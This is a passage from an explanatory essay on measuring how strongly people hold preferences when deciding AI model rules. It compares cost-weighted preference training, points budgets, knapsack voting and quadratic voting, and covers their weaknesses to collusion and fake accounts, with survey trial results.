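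Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the importance of each pair and whether it differed in substance or style. CDPO got about as many pairs right as DPO, but it got more of the expensive ones right and did worse on style, which is the trade-off the prices were supposed to produce. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CDPO won about 6% of its contests, 2.1 percentage points more than DPO and a relative gain of about 55%. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed.

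The size of the benefit also depended heavily on how close training kept the model to its starting point. At the loosest of three settings, CDPO favored the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%, but both rates were only 34% at the tightest. Whitfill and Slocum give no significance tests for this experiment, so the three-prompt test is the better evidence.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

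Some labelers name larger sums than others, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's prices by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely those prices vary. They justify this with a proof that the unit of one person's scores is arbitrary, as it was for Ana's and Ben's utilities.

Suppose Ana would pay $1 for her side of the warning question and $0.25 for her preferred tone, while Ben would pay $8 and $2. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, $0.375 for Ana and $3 for Ben, gives both people 2.67 for the warning and 0.67 for tone. Each still cares four times as much about the warning as about tone, and each would still choose the same model as before.

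The division does change the result when we add amounts across people. B won by $320 to $60 before the division, but A wins by 160 to 107 after it, the same ratio as in the vote. The totals would still be 160 and 107 if Ana were ten times richer and had said $10 and $2.50. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of income, but it also removes any difference in how much the two people have at stake.

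The proof covers only one person's preference. Whitfill and Slocum have in mind a developer who hires labelers to estimate what the developer wants. The proof suits that case because the labelers' own stakes are irrelevant. In a public consultation, the same line of code determines how much weight each citizen's preferences get.

It also assumes that everyone priced sets of items that were equally important overall. In the CardinalPrefs training data, only one labeler priced each item, so a labeler who drew mostly trivial pairs would have had their small prices stretched. Such differences probably even out over thousands of items, but they may not if each participant prices ten.

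### Prices nobody pays

The labelers never paid any money, and people tend to name higher sums when they don't have to pay them. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum consider it minor, citing *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which compared stated with actual payments in 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, but some ratios were far higher.

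Other reviews are less reassuring. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* pooled 159 comparisons from 50 papers and found that stated payments averaged 3.2 times the actual ones. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which drew on 87 studies, found that they were twice as high. It also considered common countermeasures, such as "cheap talk" (warning respondents that people usually overstate) and correcting for how certain respondents are of their answers.

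Overstatement can change the winner only if one side overstates more than the other, because multiplying every price by the same factor leaves the winner unchanged. With equal incomes, the 60 would have to inflate their prices more than 5.3 times as much as the 40 for A to win. An average bias of two or three is little evidence of whether that could happen, which depends on how much the bias varies between people.

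Asking people to spend money or points is likely to work less well for AI rules than for groceries. Nobody has ever bought the removal of a medication warning, so participants have no market price to remember. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct such preferences on the spot from cues in the question. A rule that applies to every user is also a public good, and some reviews have found a larger bias for public goods than for private ones.

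Deliberate exaggeration is a bigger danger, because people can state any amount if they don't have to pay it. On the scale from −10 to 10, A needed 29 exaggerating supporters to win against honest opponents. With stated dollars, A wins by $321 to $320 if a single supporter claims $262 instead of $1.

Collecting the money would make exaggeration expensive, but it would bring back the advantage of the rich, and the result would depend heavily on how votes are priced. Weyl's *Quadratic Voting* models vote buying when each vote costs nearly the same as the last. In equilibrium, the person with the most intense preference comes close to dictating the result, because that person keeps buying votes while everyone else finds that another vote is not worth its price.

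### A fixed number of points

Points can limit exaggeration without favoring the rich, because every participant gets the same number and can't get more. In the simplest version, constant-sum allocation, people divide 100 points among several issues according to how much each matters to them. Cumulative voting applies the same method to elections by giving voters several votes, which they may spread over the candidates or put all on one. Illinois used it to elect the lower house of its legislature until 1980, and company shareholders often use it to choose boards.

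Storable votes extend the idea to a series of yes/no decisions. In *Storable Votes*, Casella (2002) proposed letting committee members save votes from one meeting for a later one. In a later version, everyone starts with bonus votes and can add some to their regular vote when a decision matters to them.

All these methods charge a linear price, so the tenth point on an issue costs the same as the first. This gives a strategic participant a reason to spend everything on one issue. Suppose Ben has 100 points to split between the question about the warning, where his gap is 0.8, and the question about the assistant's tone, where it is 0.2. Let *q* be the chance that one more point changes the result of a question. With many participants, *q* is tiny and about the same for Ben's first point as for his hundredth. Assume for now that it is also the same for both questions.

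| Points on the warning | Points on tone | Ben's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50*q* |
| 80 | 20 | 68*q* |
| 100 | 0 | 80*q* |

The second row shows Ben's honest answer, which splits his points in proportion to his gaps. But each point he moves from tone to the warning gains him 0.6*q*, however many he has already moved, so he puts all 100 on the warning. Someone with gaps of 0.51 and 0.49 would do the same. A developer who sees a 100–0 split can therefore learn at most which issue a strategic participant puts first, which is ordinal data again.

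Even that may be wrong. If Ben thinks a point is five times as likely to change the result on tone as on the warning, a point is worth 1.0*q* to him on tone and 0.8*q* on the warning, so he puts all 100 on tone, the issue he cares about less. In *Preference expression and misrepresentation in points voting schemes*, Nitzan, Paroush and Lampert (1980) proposed judging points schemes by both how much they let people express and how easily people can misrepresent their preferences. A linear budget lets people express a lot but also makes misrepresentation easy.

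### How people spend their points

Real participants often spread their points anyway. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, asked 180 students in Zurich to vote on 24 city projects in six different formats. The vote was a mock version of participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how a city spends part of its money. The students supported 3.5 projects on average when they had 5 points to distribute, and 5.2 when they had 10. The most common split of 5 points was 2 for one project and 1 each for three others.

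The students could earn up to 20 francs extra depending on how much funding their projects won, so they had some reason to vote strategically. But when asked what had influenced their choices, they rated a project's chance of winning lowest, at 2.0 out of 5. They were also fairly consistent, in that 81% gave every project at least as many points when they had 10 to spend as when they had 5.

The extra detail made little difference to the outcome. Even ticking five projects distributed support in much the same way as the other formats, apart from unlimited approval voting. That may be because nobody in the experiment had much at stake. Yang and colleagues found that students still recommended the more expressive formats, especially ranking five projects or dividing 10 points among five they had already picked. The students found the 5-point format hardest to use, and some complained that 5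 points were too few to express what they wanted.

*Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (Wellings, Banaie Heravan et al., 2023) also found that 75% of respondents preferred cumulative voting to ranking. Only 27 students took part. When asked about voting methods in general, they leaned toward simple but less accurate methods.

Voters concentrate their votes more in real elections with a campaign. In Port Chester, a village in New York State that adopted cumulative voting in 2010, each voter had six votes. Ballot Access News' *Survey of Cumulative Voting in Port Chester* reports that 34% gave all six to one candidate. An independent who encouraged supporters to do this won a seat, while the Republicans ran six candidates and asked supporters to give each one vote. Some of the 34% may have voted honestly because they cared about only one candidate, but it's impossible to tell from the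 totals how many did so and how many were following advice.

In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) assigned how strongly each voter favored or opposed a proposal, so they could compare that strength with the votes cast. They put 182 students at two Californian universities in groups of two, three or six to vote on two or three proposals in a row. Each student saw on a computer how much the current proposal was worth to them, from −100 to 100, and was paid accordingly if their side won. The students did not know what later proposals would be worth.

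Students voted in groups of six on two proposals and could cast up to three votes on the first. In theory, their best strategy was to cast one vote if that proposal was worth less than 45 to them and all three if it was worth more than 55. Few followed these thresholds, but nearly all cast more votes when they had more at stake, and that was enough for the groups to earn almost exactly what the theory predicted.

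The theory did not always predict that storable votes would do better than ordinary voting. For groups of six with two proposals, storable votes should capture 86.5% of the possible gains and ordinary voting 80.8%. For groups of three with three proposals, storable votes should capture 80.7% and ordinary voting 85.7%. Part of the advantage in groups of six probably comes from ties, which ordinary voting settles at random. Casella's original analysis suggests that storable votes help if there are enough voters, if there are enough decisions or if opinion is not too polarized. A large consultation should meet at least the first condition.

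*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) uses survey responses to simulate larger electorates in which each voter has one bonus vote to add to a contest of their choice. In the simulations, a minority with particularly strong preferences won at least one contest with a probability of 15–30%, and total welfare rose in 85–95% of the cases where it won. These welfare figures depend on treating different people's survey answers as comparable, whereas the laboratory experiments made preference strengths comparable by paying everyone at the same rate.

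### Which issues share the budget

The choice of issues can change the result even if everybody is honest. Suppose each person splits 100 points between the medication question and one other question. The 40 opponents of the warning have a gap of 0.2 on the other question, whatever it is about. The 60 supporters have a gap of 0.1 on the warning, and their gap on the other question is 0.3 if it is about tone but 0.05 if it is about emoji.

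| Other question | How people allocate | Points for A | Points for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | In proportion to their gaps | 1,500 | 3,200 | B |
| Tone | All on their main concern | 0 | 4,000 | B |
| Emoji | In proportion to their gaps | 4,000 | 3,200 | A |
| Emoji | All on their main concern | 6,000 | 4,000 | A |

Each person's view of the warning is the same in every row. The 60 prefer to spend their points on tone when it is on the ballot, but they spend most or all of them on the warning when the alternative is emoji. A developer can therefore unintentionally decide the outcome by choosing which questions to list.

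Giving everyone 100 points also compares people, because it treats them as though they all cared equally about the listed issues taken together. Making everyone's utilities add up to 1 does much the same.

### Knapsack voting

*Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which each voter chooses spending that fits within the city's actual budget. The method then treats every dollar of every project as a separate candidate and funds the dollars with the most votes.

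In one example, three voters divide $10 among three projects. The first voter wants to spend $4, $5 and $1 on them, the second wants to spend $3, $5 and $2, and the third wants to spend all $10 on the last project. The first three dollars of the first project get two votes each, as do all five dollars of the second. The last project gets three votes for its first dollar and two for its second. That makes ten dollars with at least two votes, so the outcome is $3, $5 and $2.

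Goel and colleagues prove that honesty is always a best strategy if voters judge an outcome by how many dollars it spends as they wanted. The proof depends on this assumption. If each matching dollar is worth the same to a voter, they have no favorite project on which to concentrate, and so no longer have the incentive that undermined the 100-point budget. But a voter who cares eight times as much about one funded project as about another doesn't fit the assumption. Voters whose dollars differ in value have a weaker guarantee, that at least one best strategy never leaves out a dollar that would win anyway in favor of one they value less. Groups of voters can also gain by coordinating. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that the case for the method is clearest when projects can receive partial funding.

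In practice, knapsack ballots made voters give more weight to cost. When Goel and colleagues tested them alongside ordinary ballots in Boston in 2015, the average winning project took 18% of the budget instead of 27%. The median voter took 70 seconds to fill in the knapsack ballot and 61 to fill in the ordinary one, though only 7% of voters tried the knapsack ballot. The knapsack results also agreed somewhat better with answers to separate questions about which of two projects gave more value for money. But Yang and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical analysis in which knapsack votes did much worse than a form of approval voting at guaranteeing high total utility.

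Rules for an AI system have no obvious cost in dollars, but they compete for limited resources, such as the share of training examples devoted to each principle, which Anthropic's team had to rebalance by hand in 2023. Suppose each participant allocates 100 examples. The 60 want 5 on medication warnings and 95 on accuracy, while the 40 want all 100 on accuracy. Each of the 5 warning examples gets 60 votes and each of the last 5 accuracy examples gets 40, so the warning goes in and A wins. The 40 can't show how strongly they object, because they have already given warnings zero, the lowest number the ballot allows.

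## How quadratic voting measures strength

A linear budget rewards strategic participants for spending every point on one issue. Quadratic voting counters this by requiring more credits for each additional vote on the same question. Casting *v* votes uses *v*² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and three use 9. The same rule applies to votes for and against a proposal.

Economists suggested quadratic prices in the 1970s for deciding how much of a public good to provide. The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl later adapted them to yes/no decisions.

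### Why the price is a square

The argument is easiest to follow with money. Suppose winning is worth *w* dollars to a voter, each extra vote raises their side's chance of winning by *q*, and *v* votes cost *v*² dollars. The voter then chooses *v* to maximize

$$q\,w\,v - v^2$$

A little more voting brings an expected benefit of *qw* per vote and costs 2*v* per vote. The voter keeps buying until the two are equal, which happens at

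$$v = \frac{q\,w}{2}$$

If Ben would pay $8 to remove the medication warning and Ana would pay $1 to keep it, Ben buys eight times as many votes as Ana, as long as *q* is the same for both. (Votes can be fractions.) With 60 voters like Ana and 40 like Ben, the vote totals are in the ratio 60 to 320, so B wins. Ben has no reason to exaggerate, because any further vote would cost him more than it is worth to him.

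Other pricing rules weight strength differently. If *v* votes cost *v* to the power *a*, the number of votes a person buys is proportional to *w* raised to the power 1/(*a* − 1).

| Price of *v* votes | Ben's votes for each vote of Ana's | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v*^1.5 | 64 | 60 | 2,560 | B |
| *v*² | 8 | 60 | 320 | B |
| *v*³ | 2.8 | 60 | 113 | B |
| *v*⁷ | 1.4 | 60 | 57 | A |

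The voter with the strongest preference dominates as the price gets closer to linear, and the result approaches a simple majority vote as the price gets steeper. Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price always picks the side with the larger total willingness to pay, for any number of voters, any preferences and any shared value of *q*.

In *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms*, Eguia and Xefteris find the same pattern for a much wider class of prices. In a large society each person buys very few votes, so only the shape of the price curve near zero matters. A developer who wanted strength to count, but less than it does in a sum, could therefore choose a steeper price.

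### What the efficiency proof assumes

In reality voters don't all have the same chance of swinging the result. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, dropped that assumption and worked out how fully rational voters would behave. Their model has assumptions of its own:

- Each voter's willingness to pay is an independent draw from the same distribution, which has an upper and a lower limit.
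- Voters know this distribution and their own amount, but nobody else's.
- They care only about the outcome and their money.
- A near-tie leads to something in between the two options.

As the number of voters grows, the expected loss from choosing the side with the smaller total willingness to pay in dollars shrinks to zero. This holds in every equilibrium in which voters with the same willingness to pay buy the same number of votes.

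Almost all voters have nearly the same chance of changing the outcome. The exceptions arise because, if people expected B to win easily, they would buy few votes, and one fanatical supporter of A could then afford to buy enough to win. In equilibrium, the others buy just enough votes that only someone with an extremely strong preference would find this worthwhile. The probability that a group of *N* voters includes such a person is on the order of 1/*N*, so this risk shrinks as the group grows.

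In *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) study large groups choosing among several alternatives, where no member can pay more than they can afford. Each person pays the square of the support or opposition they express, and the others share the money.

### Credits instead of money

Measuring efficiency in dollars favors richer people. Eguia and Xefteris compare American households at the 80th and 20th percentiles of income, which earned $142,000 and $28,000 in 2019. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, the richer household has about five times as much influence as the poorer one when both care equally.

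Voice credits, an artificial currency that everyone gets in equal amounts, remove this advantage. But they also change the problem a voter faces because, unlike leftover money, leftover credits have no use unless there is another vote to spend them on.

Lalley and Weyl had in mind a long series of decisions in which people save credits for later. They also assumed that society regards the distribution of credits as fair, in the sense that a gain worth one credit counts equally whoever receives it. The theory therefore assumes a comparison between people rather than deriving it from their votes.

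Most consultations happen once. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, define a version for this case, in which the squares of a person's votes may add up to no more than a budget *B* and spending has no cost apart from using up the budget. If each vote is equally likely to matter on every question, a participant with gaps *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on chooses votes to

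$$\text{maximize } \sum_k u_k v_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k v_k^2 = B$$

Adding a little to the votes on question *k* brings a gain of *u*ₖ per vote and uses up 2*v*ₖ credits per vote. If one question offered more gain per credit than another, moving credits to it would help. At the best allocation the ratio of *u*ₖ to *v*ₖ is therefore the same everywhere, and the budget determines the rest:

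$$v_k = \frac{u_k\sqrt{B}}{\lVert u\rVert}, \qquad \lVert u\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}$$

*Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) derives this result and warns that equally effective votes are a strong assumption. It also notes that theorists had not worked out the equilibrium when several questions share a budget. Lalley and Weyl's proof covers one question and real money, so it does not automatically apply to that case.

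Ben's gaps are 0.8 on the warning and 0.2 on tone. With 100 voice credits, he now casts 9.7 votes on the warning and 2.4 on tone, instead of putting everything on the warning. Someone with gaps of 0.51 and 0.49 casts 7.2 and 6.9 votes. The ballot now records the ratio between the gaps as well as their order.

### Two questions and 100 credits

We can apply this to all 100 participants by adding a question on which the two camps also disagree. The 60 who want the warning would like a friendly tone, and the 40 who don't want it would like a neutral one. Everyone has 100 credits.

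| Gaps of the 60 (warning, tone) | Gaps of the 40 (warning, tone) | Votes on the warning | Votes on tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.1 | 74 for A, 397 for B | 595 friendly, 50 neutral |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.8 | 424 for A, 283 for B | 424 friendly, 283 neutral |

In the first row, each of the 60 casts 1.24 votes on the warning and 9.92 on tone, and each of the 40 does the reverse. Each camp wins the question it cares more about. Quadratic voting is meant to produce this result, whereas a yes/no vote would have given both questions to the 60.

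In the second row, the 40 care eight times as much as the 60 about both questions, but they lose both. Each participant cares as much about one question as the other, so each casts 7.07 votes on both and the majority wins. If the warning were the only question on the ballot, all 100 participants would spend their whole budget on it, casting 10 votes each, and A would win by 600 to 400, the same ratio as in an ordinary vote.

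The formula explains why if we picture a participant's gaps as an arrow, with one dimension for each question. Quadratic voting keeps each arrow's direction but scales them all to the same length, which is 10 for a budget of 100 credits. If we multiply all of Ben's gaps by 8, or by 1,000, his votes don't change. Credits measure how much a person cares about each item relative to the others on the ballot, but they can't show that one person cares more than another about everything.

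Casella and Sanchez give two conditions under which the votes still pick the side with the larger total. One is that the arrows have similar lengths to begin with, which they suggest may happen if there are many questions. That seems plausible if people feel strongly about some questions and weakly about others, but not if some participants simply care more about AI systems than others do. The ballots can't tell a developer which is the case. The other condition is that the developer measures total welfare with the rescaled gaps, which makes the result correct by definition. (Whether equal budgets are fair is a separate question.)

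Requiring whole votes loses a little more information. The best ballot for the 40 participants in the first row is then 10 votes on the warning and none on tone, because 10 and 1 would take 101 credits. A larger budget reduces the rounding, though Casella and Sanchez caution that people find it hard to decide among many possible allocations.

### Agreements between voters

The first votes on a question take the fewest credits, so people can gain by trading votes. Suppose one participant cares only about the warning and another only about tone. Alone, each spends 100 credits to cast 10 votes. If each instead spends 50 credits on each question, together they cast 14.1 votes on each. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* describes this trade between two voters who back different projects and calculates the same gain, a factor of √2.

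Georgescu and colleagues count collusion as strictly beneficial only if it leaves the vote totals unchanged and makes some members better off and none worse off, because they think selfish people would otherwise refuse to join. The two participants could meet these conditions by each casting 5 votes on each question. Each question would still get 10 votes, but each person would spend 50 credits instead of 100.

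Larger groups can overturn the result by coordinating. In the first row of the table, B won on the warning by 397 to 74. If the 60 agree to put half their credits on each question, they cast 424 votes on each. The 40 can't outvote them on either question, since they would cast only 400 votes even if they spent all their credits on it. The organized majority then wins both questions, as it would in an ordinary vote. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, argues that collusion is a bigger problem in quadratic voting than in ordinary elections, where people who agree to vote together still have only one vote each.

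However, each of the 60 cares eight times as much about tone as about the warning, and by their own calculation would do better to break the agreement and move their credits back to tone while the others kept to it. A secret ballot makes such a switch hard to detect.

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, used California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage as a model to estimate how many people would have to conspire to do serious damage when votes are bought with money. Three to seven people with extreme preferences could be enough if nobody suspected them and they all kept to the agreement. It would take nearly 100 if members were free to defect, and about 1,000 if the public expected a conspiracy and bought more votes in response. These are rough calculations, and Weyl put his confidence in them at 75–90%, depending on the result.

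Credits protect better against very small conspiracies, because seven people with 100 credits each can cast at most 70 votes on a question. They offer little protection against a campaign that tells thousands of supporters how to vote.

### One person with many accounts

A person who can register more than once can do this without a partner. In the first row of the table, A's supporters could close the gap on the warning with 33 fake accounts, each adding 10 votes. Ordinary voting is also vulnerable to fake accounts, but each one adds only as much as one honest voter. Under quadratic voting, a fake account can add eight times as much as a real supporter of A, who casts 1.24 votes on the warning.

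The problem is worse where votes depend on wealth. In some blockchain organizations, members hold tokens and could get votes equal to the square root of their holding. Splitting a holding evenly over *n* accounts then multiplies the votes by √*n*. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, asked whether a fee for each account would prevent this, and proved that it would not. If each extra account costs *c* tokens, the best attack with *a* tokens yields about

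$$\frac{a}{2\sqrt{c}}$$

votes. Half of the tokens go on fees, but votes again grow in proportion to wealth, which is what the square root was meant to prevent. When Bennett and colleagues applied the attack to 50 real proposals from five organizations, it multiplied an attacker's votes by between 1,172 and 4,039. In one of them, Uniswap, about $75,000 would have been enough to win a vote with $300 million at stake. The same money in a single account would have bought 1/259 of the votes needed.

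These figures don't apply to a consultation that gives equal credits to each verified person. A recruited panel like the one Anthropic used in 2023 is fairly safe, but an open website where anyone can sign up with an email address is not. Lalley and Weyl's efficiency result assumes one identity per person, and adjusting the price of votes can't replace checking who the voters are.

### Discounting votes that come from the same group

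Checking identities does not stop real people from coordinating. One reply is to give less weight to support from people who are connected to each other. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, developed such a rule for quadratic funding, a related method that tops up donations to public projects. If donor *i* gives *c*ᵢ, quadratic funding awards a project

$$\Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2 = \sum_i c_i + \sum_{i \neq j}\sqrt{c_i\,c_j}$$

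The last term is a subsidy that grows with every pair of donors, and two close friends add as much to it as two strangers. Miller and colleagues prove that this subsidy gives a project too much money when donors care about each other's benefit as well as their own. When projects compete for a fixed fund, a large group of such donors can draw money away from projects that would do more good.

Their alternative, connection-oriented quadratic funding, replaces pairs of people with pairs of groups. For each pair, it counts only donors who belong to one group and not to the other, so the subsidy rewards agreement between people with different affiliations. The same rule works for votes if we treat credits as donations and take the square root of the result. When nobody belongs to more than one group, it amounts to pooling each group's credits and treating the group as a single voter:

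$$\text{votes} = \sum_g \sqrt{\text{credits spent by group } g}$$

Suppose the developer treats the 60 and the 40 as separate groups and applies the rule to each side of the warning question.

| How the 60 vote | Ordinary quadratic votes | Discounted votes | Winner after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each for themselves | 74 for A, 397 for B | 9.6 for A, 62.8 for B | B |
| Half their credits on each question | 424 for A, 397 for B | 54.8 for A, 62.8 for B | B |

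The agreement no longer guarantees that the 60 will win both questions. They could still win both by each putting 66 credits on the warning, but only if the 40 don't respond by moving their own credits to tone.

The result depends on how people are grouped. If everyone spends all 100 of their credits on the warning question, A wins by 77 to 63 when there are two groups. If the developer instead classifies B's 40 supporters as ten groups of four, B's total rises to 200 and B wins, although nobody has changed their vote.

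Miller and colleagues ran into this difficulty at Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software. They had little information about donors' social lives, so they grouped donors by the projects they supported. An early version grouped people together only if they had supported exactly the same projects. The platform dropped it because colluders could have evaded it by adding small donations to different projects. An earlier formula with stronger mathematical guarantees had paid every project nearly the same amount, which worried people who expected good projects to get more.

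Organizers used the later version, alone or blended with ordinary quadratic funding, in 32 of 38 funding rounds, and all eight organizers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed thought it distributed money better. But one of them noted that donors who independently reach the same conclusion lose influence as if they had colluded, and four worried that smaller rewards for popularity would discourage people from taking part.

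In simulations with 25 donors in five groups, the new rule produced at least as much total welfare as ordinary quadratic funding, even when the groups were a poor guide to who cared about whom. Miller and colleagues describe the voting version but did not test it. (An earlier workshop paper, Miller, Kanich and Weyl (2024), in *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*, had already proposed the approach for decisions about AI alignment.)

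Grouping people by their votes would be a particularly bad choice for a consultation on AI behavior. If 60 strangers all want a medication warning because they have read the same medical advice, their agreement is a reason to take the warning seriously. Grouping people by something else, such as region or the organization that recruited them, would avoid some of this problem but miss many real campaigns.

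### Guessing when a vote will matter

Voters are also likely to misjudge their chance of changing the result. With credits, overestimating this chance by the same factor on every question does no harm, because voters still split their budget the same way. The split changes if they think one question is closer than another. If Ben again thinks a vote is five times as likely to matter on tone as on the warning, he casts 7.8 votes on tone and 6.2 on the warning. This still reverses his priorities, but much less drastically than with linear points.

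The result can hold despite large errors of this kind. In the first row of the two-question table, A would win on the warning only if each of the 40 thought a vote was more than 42 times as likely to matter on tone as on the warning.

In the version with money, differences between people matter too, because someone who overestimates their influence buys too many votes. Weyl calculates the loss for a large, evenly balanced electorate in which errors are unrelated to preferences:

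$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the factor by which people misjudge their influence. A loss of 50% is as bad as tossing a coin. At *σ* = 0.5 the loss is about 5%. Majority voting loses about 10% on the same measure if preferences follow a bell curve, so quadratic voting does worse only when *σ* is above about 0.76.

Errors that favor one side are harder to dismiss. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so supporters of the likely loser expect a closer contest than supporters of the favorite do, and buy more votes. In the examples Weyl studied, quadratic voting never lost more than 5% this way, while majority voting often lost more than 10%. But where opinion was symmetric, only quadratic voting lost anything.

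Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that such calculations describe real voters. They expect social and psychological forces to determine most voting behavior, as in ordinary elections, where hardly anyone's reason for voting is the chance of breaking a tie. This objection is probably more serious for money than for credits. Someone who sees no chance of changing the result has no selfish reason to spend a dollar, but loses nothing by spending credits. If people then spend credits to express what they care about, their votes may still be roughly proportional to their gaps. Experiments such as those in *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) can test this.

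When there are three or more options, voters have another reason to consider which ones are likely to win. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a voter can sometimes do better by giving more votes to a second choice than to a favorite. A participant who likes the one-line answer best, but thinks it can't win, has reason to spend their credits on the contest between A and B.

### Who writes the list of questions

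As with linear points, the winner can depend on which questions share a budget. Quadratic voting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The next table uses the earlier gaps. The 60 had gaps of 0.1 on the warning, 0.3 on tone and 0.05 on emoji, and the 40 had gaps of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2.

| Questions that share the budget | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and tone | 190 | 388 | B |
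| Warning and emoji | 537 | 388 | A |
| Warning, tone and emoji | 187 | 377 | B |

Leaving out tone again gives the warning to the 60.

When voters have a fixed budget, adding an option can change which of two other options is ahead, because people who care about the new option have to take credits from somewhere else. Georgescu and colleagues prove that adding an irrelevant option does not change this order, but their proof requires that nobody changes their votes on the existing options.

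Even careful organizers have to make such choices. Casella and Sanchez started with ten ballot proposals for California and kept four after a pilot survey of 94 people. They wanted proposals that voters could understand, that some felt strongly about and that were unlikely to end in a landslide. They acknowledge that the strengths they measured are relative to those four. A developer could let participants propose the questions, as Polis does with statements, and fix the list before anyone votes. That would make it harder to choose questions to get a particular result, but a participant's votes on the warning would still depend on the other questions on the list.

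## What trials of quadratic voting found

The formulas describe how a rational participant would spend 100 credits, but real participants have to understand how credits convert to votes, and they may not weigh every question against the others. Researchers have tested, mostly on American political issues, whether quadratic votes reflect how much people care. Two studies have used the method for questions about AI behavior.

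### Votes compared with donations and letters

The most informative trial judged people's answers by what they were willing to give up. In October 2018, Cavaillé and colleagues surveyed more than 3,500 American adults from a panel built to represent the population. Everyone gave an opinion on the same ten policies, including gun control, a border wall and a $15 minimum wage. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three formats:

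- a seven-point scale from strong opposition (−3) to strong support (+3)
- the same scale, followed by a question about how important the issue was to them personally, from 1 to 5 (the researchers multiplied the two answers to get a signed strength)
- quadratic voting, with 100 credits for the ten policies

The participants were then told that they had entered a lottery with $100 prizes. They could promise part of a prize to one of four groups, which campaigned for or against gun control or immigration, and keep the rest. (The researchers never made the donations, because they realized too late that they could not use tax-exempt research money for politics. Participants did not know this when they decided.)

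Four months later, about 1,570 people answered a second survey with two more tasks. They could write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also change a gift to another participant after hearing that this person had donated to groups that supported immigration and opposed gun control.

For each format, the researchers fitted a line relating people's answers to their behavior. A steeper line means that people at opposite ends of the scale differed more in their behavior. The table shows how much steeper the line was with quadratic voting, in standard deviations of the behavior, with standard errors in brackets.

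| Behavior | Compared with the plain scale | Compared with the scale plus importance |
|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | 0.59 (0.14) | 0.38 (0.14) |
| Donation on immigration | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.14) |
| Length of letter on abortion | 0.68 (0.21) | 0.36 (0.22) |
| Length of letter on minimum wage | 0.03 (0.24) | 0.05 (0.28) |
| Cut to the gift, in dollars | 0.46 (0.34) | −0.06 (0.35) |
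| Cut to the gift, as a share | 0.98 (0.37) | 0.49 (0.37) |

For gun control, 0.59 standard deviations is about $20. Quadratic voting clearly did better than the plain scale on both donations, the abortion letters and one of the two measures of the gift, but had no visible advantage on the minimum wage letters. Its advantage over the scale plus the importance question was clearly larger than chance would explain only for gun control. Adding the importance question to the plain scale raised the slope by 0.20 for gun donations, 0.19 for immigration donations and 0.38 for abortion letters. These increases are between a third and just over half of the gain from quadratic voting.

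These lines compare different people, so the trial also bears on interpersonal comparison. On average, people who cast more votes for gun control gave more money to support it. If giving up money is the test, this is some reason to treat a larger vote as a sign of a stronger preference. The usual objection to measuring preferences in dollars still applies, since $20 matters more to a poor participant than to a rich one. Cavaillé and colleagues themselves question whether two people who each cast three votes care equally about the issue.

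### What a steeper line means

Part of the advantage may come from where each scale ends. The researchers rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1. They used end points of −3 and 3 for the plain scale, and −7 and 7 for quadratic voting because few people cast more than seven votes on one issue.

Suppose strong supporters of gun control give $30 more to that cause than strong opponents do. If supporters answer 3 and opponents answer −3 on the seven-point scale, a line relating donations to answers rises by $30 from one end of the scale to the other. If the same supporters cast three votes for and the same opponents cast three against, on a scale from −7 to 7, the line rises by $70 when extended to both ends. The larger rise would not make the votes any better than the answers at predicting who donates.

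Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that noise grew along with the signal, so the ratio between them stayed roughly stable. Their better evidence is that average donations kept rising with the number of votes. Many of those voters would probably have given the same answer, "strongly favor", on the plain scale. Quadratic voting seemed to separate them by how much they cared, but the slopes exaggerate how well it did so.

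The trial cannot show whether quadratic pricing matters, because no group had a budget with linear pricing. The researchers leave open whether most of the benefit came from making people consider the issues together. The votes also decided nothing, so participants had no reason to vote strategically or to coordinate. Their behavior supports the idea that people use credits to express what they care about, but it does not show how they would vote if a campaign were trying to win.

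### People with something at stake

Political scientists have often found only a weak link between people's policy opinions and their material interests. Cavaillé and colleagues suspected that rating scales hide part of this link. On the seven-point scale, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women. With quadratic voting, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes they cast for equal pay. Support for parental leave showed a similar pattern among people who had just had a child or planned to have one.

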